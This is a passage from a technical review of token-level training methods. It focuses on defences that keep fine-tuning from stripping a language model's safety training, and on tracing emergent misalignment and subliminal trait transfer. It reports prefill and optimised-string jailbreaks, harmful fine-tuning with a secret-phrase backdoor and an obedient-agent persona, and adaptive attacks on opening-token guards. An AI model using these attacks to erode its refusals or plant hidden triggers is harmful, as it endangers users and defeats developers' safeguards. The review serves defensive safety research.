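| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 2,215 |

SimPO does not weight tokens, but it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. TGDPO weights tokens using a separately trained model. It leads SimPO by 5.5 points before the correction for answer length but trails it by 1.1 points afterward. Se-DPO's answers are 21% longer than DPO's, but the correction only reduces its lead over DPO from 9.8 points to 9.2.

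Comparisons need to control for more than length. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, Se-DPO scored 6.9 and DPO scored 8.2. In a second run with different preference labels, Se-DPO scored above 9 for writing and role-play but between 3.9 and 4.6 for maths, coding and reasoning.

*TokenRatio* has the clearest result on length. In a 200-prompt test of helpfulness and harmlessness, two judges gave it the highest length-controlled win rates, and its answers were shorter than those of the competing methods. *GAW-PO* avoids length bias by using only benchmarks with checkable answers, so its effect on open-ended answers is unknown. For truncated DPO, keeping half of each response matched full training whether or not the results were corrected for length. But truncating by a percentage leaves the longer response longer, so a reward model could still learn to prefer longer responses.

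### Rankings that change during training

Zhao and colleagues also tracked implicit rewards while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 pairs with ordinary DPO. At 15 checkpoints, they ranked the tokens in 200 other examples by implicit reward. Only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end. In a separate run with Se-DPO, the overlap for the learned weights was 33.6%.

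The early and later lists share about 56% of their tokens, whereas two randomly chosen fifths would share 20%, so the early ranking partly predicts the later one. Some turnover is inevitable because every implicit reward is exactly zero at the first step, and the ranking is still very noisy after a few updates. A useful control would be to compare the final lists from two complete runs with the data in a different order. If those lists also shared only about 56% of their tokens, the turnover would reflect the ranking's general instability rather than a change in which tokens matter as training goes on.

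The main evidence against fixed token weights is a version of Se-DPO that computes them once and freezes them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 41.2% of comparisons, hardly more than DPO's 40.8% and far below the 50.6% Se-DPO won when the weights were updated throughout training. But this version froze the weights at the end of the warm-up, after about 4% of training, when the token ranking was least reliable. SePO and the best version of TIS-DPO take their fixed scores from a model that has finished DPO training, so the 56% overlap doesn't count against them in the same way. A useful further test would be to train a fresh model with the token weights from the end of a Se-DPO run.

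An implicit reward also measures how much a token's probability has already changed, not how much the model could still learn from it. "Two" may top the final list because the model has finished learning it. A fixed list of important tokens therefore depends on the checkpoint that produced it. The list also has to identify tokens in context, because the same word can have different weights in different places. In one of *GAW-PO*'s examples, a rejected answer about chemistry uses the word "acid" several times, and the word has a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong.

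## Protecting safety training by masking or constraining tokens

Many providers let customers fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, which can undo its safety training. Because the provider runs the fine-tuning, it can limit how much each token of the customer's data changes the model. Researchers have tried this on the first five tokens of each response, on the tokens a harmful model would predict, and on fifty words typical of refusals.

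### How further fine-tuning erodes refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the average loss and gradient norm at each token position. Their measurements prompted much of the work in this section. Both quantities were much higher over the first few tokens, where the aligned model assigned high probability to a refusal but the data contained a compliant answer. The model's predictions also changed most at those positions. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

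Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a similar effect. An aligned model starts many ordinary answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while datasets for summarising conversations or writing database queries usually start with the answer itself. The first tokens therefore have large gradients here too. Training away the friendly opening also affects refusals, because they start at the same positions and use the same weights. Most of the increase in attack success came in the first ten steps, after which the rate was 22.1% for the summaries and 13.6% for the queries. After more than 600 steps, it was only 25.5% and 14.9%.

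Qi and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and one of their control experiments supports it. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps and changed nothing else, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, with no loss of quality in the summaries. The gradual increase made no difference for the 100 harmful examples, but it may be most of the defence a provider needs when the data is harmless.

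### Constraining the first five tokens

For harmful data, Qi and colleagues changed the loss so that each token has less influence as its probability rises above its value in the original aligned model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\Big(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big)$$

Its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient with a weight on each token. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one, the weight is

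$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the first step $\rho_t = 1$, so every weight is 1 and training is the same as SFT. When a token is ten times as likely as at the start, its weight is 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$, 0.48 with $\beta_t = 0.5$ and 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so later tokens train almost as in SFT.

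The weight is always positive, so the loss slows the rise in a token's probability but never lowers it. In effect, the loss acts as a soft mask that takes effect gradually. If the losses on later tokens make a compliant opening more likely through the shared parameters, this loss does not reverse the change.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Warm-up" is the gradual rise in the learning rate. The second row's data trains the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. The third row's data trains it to comply only when a request contains a secret phrase, and that row's rates are for requests with the phrase.

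| Fine-tuning data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient agent | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Secret phrase | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The constraint does little in the first few steps, when the weights are still close to 1, and an unprotected model stops refusing within about the same number of steps. This is why the warm-up matters so much in the first two rows. On the harmless datasets, adding the constraint to the warm-up made almost no difference.

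The constraint reduced task performance only slightly in most cases. Llama's score fell from 51.7% to 50.1% on summaries and from 99.1% to 98.5% on queries. Its accuracy on grade-school maths fell further, from 41.7% to 37.4%, while Gemma-7B's did not fall. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate against Gemma was 1.9% with the constraint and 81.6% without it.

The later tokens of the harmful answers kept nearly their full weight through 25 passes over the data, and the model still refused, so most of the signal that removed refusals in this attack evidently came from the first five positions. A uniform $\beta_t$ of 0.1 gave almost no protection (86.2%). A uniform 2 gave a rate of 0.5% but reduced maths accuracy to 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before any fine-tuning. A uniform 0.5 came fairly close to the main setting, with 7.2% on the harmful examples and 34.8% on maths.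 Concentrating the constraint on the start therefore gives a better trade-off but isn't essential. The experiment lacks a control with an equally strong constraint on five tokens from the middle of the response.

### Training on recovery examples

The constrained loss preserves whatever safety training a model already has, including its weaknesses. To make the safety training itself deeper, Qi and colleagues used recovery examples, which consist of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal:

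$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})$$

The harmful tokens $h_{\leq k}$ serve as context and are masked from the loss, so the model learns to abandon a harmful answer without learning to write one. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Like Young's recovery penalty, this method trains the model on openings it would almost never write by itself.

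Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests. They mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table's fine-tuning rows give the attack success rate after ordinary SFT on that data.

| Attack or further training | Original model | With recovery training |
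|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Most harmful of many sampled answers | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the obedient agent | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the secret phrase | 90.9 | 80.0 |

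Recovery training nearly eliminated the prefill attack it was designed for and helped against the other two attacks on the finished model. It also protected the model from harmless fine-tuning, but protected it much less from fine-tuning on harmful data, probably because the new habit is stored in the same weights as the old one and an attacker's examples can train it away. Adding the constrained loss and warm-up brought the rate on the harmful examples down to 5.2%, no better than the 4.6% they achieved without recovery training.

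Some of the improvement might come from additional safety training, since the original model had already been through some. To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals, using the same safety data. A 25-token prefill still succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% after training with recovery examples. The position of the refusal in the training text therefore matters far more than the additional refusals.

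### Masking the tokens a harmful model would predict

The simplest mask based on Qi and colleagues' measurements removes the loss on the first few tokens of every response. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the first five tokens in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. The model was safer than after ordinary SFT but did worse on the customer's task. In many harmless examples, the first five tokens contain the answer, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

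A fixed mask also leaves some of the harmful signal in place. Li and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each prediction away from the original safe model and towards a deliberately harmful one. The shift was largest at the start of responses, but it also occurred at middle and late positions, on tokens that looked innocuous as well as tokens that named crimes.

Their method, TOSS, selects tokens by content instead. It trains two reference models from the aligned model, one on harmful answers and one on good examples of the customer's kind of task, and scores each token in the customer's data by

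$$s(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{harm}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{task}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This score is an excess loss, the token's loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful model. If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 60% and the task model gives it 20%, the score is 1.10. If both give it 30%, the score is zero, even if the word looks harmful out of context. TOSS discards the tokens with the highest scores, as Masud and Parvez did to suppress emergent misalignment.

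TOSS ranks all response tokens in the dataset together and masks the highest-scoring 10%, so a harmful example can lose most of its tokens while a harmless one loses none. Masking 10% of the tokens in each example, or dropping whole examples by their average score, produced much less safe models.

A variant called TOSS-Pro also improves the harmful reference model. It finds the examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, adds those examples in full to the harmful model's training data, retrains the model and scores everything again. Li and colleagues ran two rounds of this.

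The method was tested on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary SFT, so SFT itself scores 50% by definition. SEAL is an earlier method that drops whole examples.

| Training | Safety win rate, HEx-PHI | Attack success rate | Harmfulness score, 1 to 5 | Task win rate |
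|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.0 | 87.0 | 4.18 | 50.0 |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 65.0 | 82.7 | 3.52 | 48.0 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 73.9 | 3.02 | 57.4 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 54.5 | 2.72 | 68.4 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 43.6 | 2.09 | 68.9 |

The win rates make the models look safer than they are. TOSS-Pro almost always beats a badly damaged model, but it still fails to refuse 43.6% of harmful requests. That figure may be too high, because Li and colleagues count refusals by searching for stock phrases. Such a search could miss one of their sample answers, in which the protected model turns down a dangerous request in a chatty tone and suggests healthy snacks. The harmfulness score, assigned by a judge model, also improves substantially.

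The random mask should barely change the model, yet its safety win rate was 65%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 49%, so differences of about 15 points on this measure may be noise. TOSS beat the random mask by more than that on both models.

How much of the gain comes from selecting tokens within an example is less certain. TOSS may work mainly by neutralising the 22,000 harmful examples, since it removes far more tokens from them than from harmless ones. Li and colleagues also tested a dataset with no explicitly harmful content, where that can't be the explanation. On that dataset, TOSS and SEAL had nearly the same safety win rate on HEx-PHI (55.8% and 55.6%), but TOSS did better on a second safety test (57.6% against 51.8%) and on the task (60.6% against 52.4%). Training on the main dataset without any of the known harmful examples would give a useful upper limit for comparison.

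### Holding the model's confidence on safety words

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the model back when its predictions for certain words drift, whereas a mask can only exclude tokens from training. To choose these words, the method, PACT, has an aligned model answer harmful questions, then runs both that model and its base model over the answers. It gives each word in the vocabulary a score $d(v)$, the average amount by which the aligned model's probability for the word exceeds the base model's. The 50 highest-scoring words are the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma.

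To check that these 50 safety tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' probabilities while the base model was answering harmful requests. Strongly raising the probabilities cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens left it about the same, at 35.0%. This shows that the safety tokens can steer the model towards safe answers, as forced refusal openings do. Banning the safety tokens raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%, which is weaker evidence that safety depends on them, since most answers stayed safe.

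During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty to the ordinary loss at every response position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{S}\big), \qquad q(v) = \frac{d(v)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} d(u)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)}$$

Here, $S$ is the set of 50 words, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen aligned model, $\pi_\theta^{S}$ is the new model's prediction restricted to $S$, and $\lambda$ is 3. The factor $d(v)$ shifts the target from the aligned model's prediction toward words with higher scores. If the aligned model gives "I" and "can" the same probability but "I" has three times the score, their target proportions are 75% and 25%.

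The target $q$ sums to 1 over the 50 words. If $\pi_\theta^{S}$ does too, the penalty depends only on the proportions among those words, and a model could cut their combined probability from 98% to 1% without increasing the penalty. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that PACT kept the average logit of the safety tokens much closer to its original value than SFT did over the first four positions, although the logit still fell.

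#### Correcting the reference model

PACT has a further problem when the customer's data is harmful. The aligned model has to read the harmful answer as context, and because its alignment is shallow, it soon stops expecting a refusal. The penalty would then hold the new model to predictions that are themselves compliant. Wang and colleagues therefore run the aligned model a second time on the response alone, without the user's request, and mix the two sets of logits. The share of the second set is

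$$c_t = \sigma\big(I_\theta(t) - I_{\text{alone}}(t)\big)$$

where $I$ is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A model that is sure which safety token comes next needs only a few, so $I$ is small. Since $I$ lies between 0 and 1, $c_t$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. The correction is thus never fully off or fully on at the start of a response, and it fades at later positions.

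This correction mattered more than the choice of words. The table adds one component at a time and gives the attack success rate on the StrongREJECT and HarmBench benchmarks after fine-tuning on news classification with 10% harmful data.

| Penalty | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| With the weights $d(v)$ | 18.9 | 51.5 |
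| With the corrected reference | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| With the correction fading later in the response | 5.8 | 13.5 |

Restricting the penalty to 50 words lowered the HarmBench rate by 4 points, adding the weights lowered it by another 17.5, and correcting the reference lowered it by 41. Task accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3%, so the narrower penalty didn't noticeably help the task either. The experiment didn't include a whole-vocabulary penalty with the corrected reference, which might have worked just as well. Protection also stayed fairly stable as the number of words rose from 50 to 1,600. Fifty words seem to be enough for this method, but these results don't show that using so few is an advantage.

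#### A second test of the constrained loss

Wang and colleagues also tested the constrained loss from Qi and colleagues. Each run used 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, followed by task accuracy.

| Model and task | SFT | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 94.5 / 81.7 | 80.0 / 56.0 | 29.5 / 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.0 / 95.9 | 45.5 / 92.3 | 20.5 / 92.8 |
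| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0 / 89.9 | 45.5 / 89.3 | 13.5 / 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 87.0 / 75.6 | 78.5 / 77.6 | 0.0 / 75.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 86.0 / 75.7 | 42.5 / 78.6 | 14.5 / 79.8 |

PACT was the safest of the three in every row. Its accuracy was close to SFT's or better, except on sentiment, where it was three points lower. But it did not fully preserve the safety of the original model. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's attack success rate on HarmBench was 7%.

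The constrained loss did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own experiments. One likely reason is that training ran for 7,500 steps (three passes over 5,000 examples, two per step), compared with about 50 steps for Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. Suppose the aligned model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.1% as the first token of an answer. By the time training has raised that probability to 50%, the loss's weight on that token has fallen to 0.09, but this is still enough to keep raising the probability over thousands of steps. The models, learning rates and safety judges also differed, and the new setup may not have included the warm-up that the method depends on.

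### Recovering later in a response

Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also start with a refusal and fail much later in its answer, so protecting the start is not enough. Their training defence extends recovery examples to the whole length of a response. For each harmful request, they take 32 partial responses in which a refusal has turned harmful at different points, and pick the one from which the current model is least likely to return to refusing. They then train the model to produce the refusal from there.

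To make that choice, the method scores each partial response $\tau$ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi_\theta(h \mid \tau) - \max_{r} \frac{1}{|r|} \log \pi_\theta(r \mid \tau)$$

The first term is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful text $h$, which has $n$ tokens. The second is the same average for the most likely of four stock refusals. A high score means that continuing is more likely per token than refusing. The worst case changes as the model learns, so the method resembles adversarial training, in which a model trains on the inputs it currently handles worst. Half of the total loss comes from ordinary instructions, to preserve the model's usefulness.

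The table compares this with recovery examples at the start of the response. The two figures in each cell are attack success rates for 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Model | Training | Failure later in a refusal | Prefill at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ordinary refusals | 76.6 / 85.8 | 75.3 / 84.3 |
| | recovery at the start | 18.4 / 34.3 | 3.8 / 20.9 |
| | worst case anywhere | 2.7 / 5.9 | 6.5 / 21.2 |
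| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | recovery at the start | 18.3 / 35.3 | 1.3 / 29.0 |
| | worst case anywhere | 1.9 / 10.4 | 1.6 / 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | recovery at the start | 13.2 / 24.8 | 7.1 / 22.6 |
| | worst case anywhere | 0.3 / 6.6 | 13.8 / 29.2 |

Recovery training at the start carries over surprisingly well to later positions, given that it never includes a failure there. It removes about three quarters of Llama-2's later failures with 25 tokens of harmful text, which is another sign that training at one position affects others. The new method removes most of the rest but protects Gemma somewhat less well against prefills. Both methods used harmful text of exactly 50 tokens in training, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the length, so their original recovery method might do better than this version.

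Counting stock refusal phrases favours both methods to some extent, because both train the model to write a refusal right after the harmful text. A model that apologised and then resumed the harmful answer would still be counted as refusing. The paper presents the method as a first step towards training for recovery anywhere in a response.

### Knowledge of the harmful data

The constrained loss needs no harmful data, only a frozen copy of the aligned model. PACT needs harmful questions, which the aligned model answers, and a base model for comparison. Recovery training and Lyu and colleagues' method need both harmful questions and harmful answers, though 256 examples were enough for Qi and colleagues' version. None of these methods requires the provider to know what the customer's harmful examples look like.

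TOSS depends more on such knowledge. In the main experiment, the examples for its harmful reference model and the harmful part of the customer's dataset both came from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. With 1,300 harmful examples for the reference model, TOSS's safety win rate on Llama-2 was about 70%. With 500, it was 44%, worse than with no defence. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro raised both rates to about 74%, but TOSS-Pro takes its new material from the customer's dataset, which contained 22,000 harmful examples, and it would have much less to use if there were only a few hundred.

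Li and colleagues also left privacy violations out of the reference data and added them to the customer's data. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 53.0%, compared with 87.6% after SFT. But HEx-PHI covers eleven kinds of harm, so this average gives little information about privacy.

### Attackers who adapt

An attack that optimises a string against the defended model adapts to that model's weights, though not necessarily to the design of the defence. After recovery training, this attack still succeeded 18–19% of the time on Qi and colleagues' two benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues reduced the attack's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests, but they compared their model only with the original, so it is unclear how much their method adds to recovery training. They did not report how well their defence withstands later harmful fine-tuning.

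The main tests of the constrained loss, TOSS and PACT used harmful data that was fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence, which is an easier test than an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks may defeat the constrained loss. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, found that guarding the opening tokens stopped several earlier fine-tuning attacks but gave little protection against one designed with such guards in mind. Those guards acted while the model was generating text, so the study did not directly test the constrained loss, but both defences assume that a safe opening leads to a safe answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) likewise concludes that alignment at the start of a response is far from adequate.

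Protecting a few tokens therefore takes little extra compute and helps against careless or crudely poisoned data, but it isn't enough against someone who knows which tokens the provider protects. It also works only while the provider controls the training, because anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss. The only remaining protection is then the safety training already in the weights.

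## Tracing unwanted traits to training tokens and auditing fine-tunes

A company that receives a model someone else fine-tuned may be able to find out what the training changed and which tokens were responsible. Researchers have mostly tested this on unwanted traits that arise through emergent misalignment, where the training data is visibly bad but only on one subject, or through subliminal learning, where the data looks meaningless.

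### Emergent misalignment and confident wording

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Masud and Parvez recount that the same code largely did not have this effect when the surrounding text presented it as teaching material. The same target tokens can therefore teach different traits in different contexts, and a list of dangerous words could not explain the difference.

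Masud and Parvez studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice and released as a LoRA adapter. LoRA makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by leaving the model's weight matrices unchanged and training a small low-rank addition to each. The training data has 6,849 examples, each pairing a medical question with a fluent but wrong answer, and the answers total 409,330 tokens.

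Their method, TAME, scales the update by a factor $\lambda$ and measures how each token's log-probability changes:

$$s_{\text{local}} = \frac{\log \pi_{\theta_0 + 0.25\Delta\theta}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{0.25}$$

Suppose the token "safely" has a probability of 1% in the original model, 1.6% with a quarter of the update and 8% with all of it. The token's total score is 2.08, and its local score, which approximates the slope at the original model, is 1.88. The two scores ranked the tokens similarly (rank correlation 0.81), and the analysis uses the total score. Scoring an example takes three forward passes and no gradients.

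The top 1% of tokens held 9.6% of the total positive score, the top 5% held 32% and the top 10% held half. A Qwen model gave nearly the same figures. The scores are concentrated, but about two thirds of the total lies outside the top 5% of tokens.

Medical terms such as "dose" and "insulin" made up 2.9% of the tokens but only 0.44% of the score within the top 1%. Words that express assurance, play down a risk or generalise, such as "completely", "safe", "unnecessary" and "usually", made up 5.3% of the tokens and 12.9% of that score. Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend more on the unwarranted certainty of the wording than on the flawed content. But their word lists don't cleanly separate the two. The list of confident words includes "not", "should", "skip" and "unnecessary", and in a sentence such as "antibiotics are unnecessary", the word "unnecessary" is the medical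 error.

#### The rarity control

Since the scores correlate with surprisal, confident words might score highly only because they are less predictable. To check this, Masud and Parvez divided the tokens into five equal groups by surprisal. Within each group $q$, they compared how common a category $c$ is among the top-scoring 1% of tokens with how common it is in the group as a whole:

$$E(c, q) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{top } 1\%,\, q)}{P(c \mid q)}$$

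A value above 1 means the category is over-represented among tokens of similar rarity. The table gives the values for confident words. In the second row, each score is relative to the average score in its response, which removes shifts that affect the whole response.

| | Most predictable fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Least predictable fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
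| Llama, relative to the response | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.49 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

The result holds in Llama. In Qwen the median is only 1.10, and it falls to 0.77 relative to the response, so Masud and Parvez limit their claim about wording to Llama. The Qwen result may be less negative than its median suggests. Scores rise with surprisal, so most of the top 1% probably lies in the two least predictable groups, where confident words were still over-represented by 59%.

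A further control would be a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. Good medical advice also contains "important" and "safe", so an update that only taught the model to sound like a doctor might make the same words more likely.

#### The removal test

Masud and Parvez ran their removal test on a Llama student with 1 billion parameters and repeated it on a Qwen student with 1.5 billion. After training, each student answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100.

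| Student and training | Misaligned answers | Alignment | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 95.2 | 87.9 |
| Llama, all tokens | 8.6% | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| Llama, random 40% masked | 8.0% | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama, top 40% masked | 0.4% | 93.5 | 87.4 |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen, all tokens | 4.5% | 79.4 | 71.3 |
| Qwen, random 40% masked | 6.4% | 78.8 | 71.9 |
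| Qwen, top 40% masked | 0.1% | 95.5 | 91.6 |

The targeted mask worked in Qwen as it had in Llama. The masks came from the scores of larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the ranking carries over between model sizes within a family. The rankings also agree fairly well between families, with a correlation of 0.72 over about 256,000 word positions.

A simpler explanation is that the masked students learned much less of everything. The top 10% of tokens held half the score, so masking 40% removed most of what the update had taught. The masked Llama student's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) on unseen bad advice was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary training. Masud and Parvez reply that masking mainly reduced learning of the targeted wording. Perplexity on confident words was 29.4, compared with 8.0 under the random mask, while perplexity on medical terms was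 5.4, compared with 4.2. But correct advice uses the same medical terms, so predicting them well doesn't show that the student learned to give bad advice. Asking the student medical questions would have tested whether it did.

The experiment covers one kind of advice, with one training run per condition. The confidence intervals reflect only the sampling of answers. The most useful addition would be a mask that removes low-scoring tokens with the same surprisal. Masud and Parvez list this as future work, along with masks smaller than 40%.

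#### Blocking features instead of tokens

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did measure whether their model kept the narrow behaviour. They looked for features in the model's internal state that made a normal model misaligned when strengthened and made a misaligned model behave better when weakened. During fine-tuning, they applied a penalty only when one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than its value in the original model. Averaged over six kinds of flawed data, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. Performance on the narrow task, which was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, fell by only 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

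This supports the idea that the broad trait can be separated from the flawed content. However, misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Masud and Parvez trained for two passes over the data, so we don't know whether a token mask would also stop working with longer training. The unmasked tokens might eventually teach the trait through the shared weights.

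### Subliminal learning and divergence tokens

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model in its system prompt to love owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out visible references to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* reports that the share of answers naming owls rose from 1.1% to 30.7%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across three runs. Numbers from a misaligned teacher raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 29.5%.

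The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, which suggests that the numbers carry traces specific to that model. One early explanation was token entanglement, in which making a certain number more likely also makes a certain animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer still occurred without the entangled tokens, and traced it to divergence tokens instead.

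To find divergence tokens, a researcher gives the same preceding text to several copies of the teacher, each with a different preference. A position holds a divergence token if the copies would continue the text differently, for example if the owl-loving copy would write 7 and the cat-loving copy would write 3. Such positions are sparse, yet training on them alone was enough to transfer the preference.

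*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* applies the removal test to another trait, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Seven of eight student models picked up the teacher's preference, though the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which was within the noise. This supports Schrodi and colleagues' finding, but only in one model and for a small effect.

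#### Five tokens with most of the gap

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* offers a reason for the sparsity. It defines the preference gap of a response $r$ as the difference between its log-probability under the biased system prompt and its average log-probability under $K$ neutral ones:

$$G(x, r) = \log P(r \mid s_{\text{biased}}, x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(r \mid s_k, x)$$

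The gap is a sum over tokens. A number with a probability of 30% under the owl prompt and 20% under the neutral prompts contributes 0.41. When the biased teacher wrote the response, the expected gap is an average of KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\text{biased}}}[G(x, r)] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{biased}} \,\|\, P_k\big) \geq 0$$

The teacher's text is therefore more likely, on average, with the biased prompt than without it whenever that prompt changes the teacher's predictions at all, even if every response is a list of numbers.

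In each sequence, the five tokens with the largest gaps held 71% of the total absolute gap for the misaligned teacher and 67% for the owl-loving one. The sequences averaged about 39 tokens, so five is roughly an eighth of a sequence. If the gaps were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, the top five of 39 would hold about 31%, so the measured gaps are much more concentrated than random ones. Some of this concentration probably comes from the format, because commas and spaces are equally predictable under every prompt. The analysis doesn't measure how many of the five are divergence tokens, so the link between large gaps and divergence tokens is plausible but indirect.

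An example's gap only weakly predicts how training on it affects the trait. After one update on a single example, the correlation between the gap and the change in a measure of the trait was 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the change was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over many examples raises a correlation by removing noise, but the result also fits the paper's explanation that small changes in the same direction add up to what it calls trait-direction drift.

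The paper's defence uses this drift, adding a penalty when the student's log-probabilities on a fixed set of questions move outside a narrow band. The penalty lowered the misaligned rate in Qwen from 29.5% to 6.4% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. Matching that reduction with a KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The defence works for a trait the developer has thought to measure.

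### The steering-vector account

Divergence tokens locate the signal in the data, but they don't explain how a choice between 7 and 3 teaches a student to like cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a single steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's internal state. They computed the teacher's vector as the average effect of the system prompt on that state, and the student's as the average effect of the fine-tuning:

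$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the internal state and "ref" is the model that both teacher and student start from. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1.

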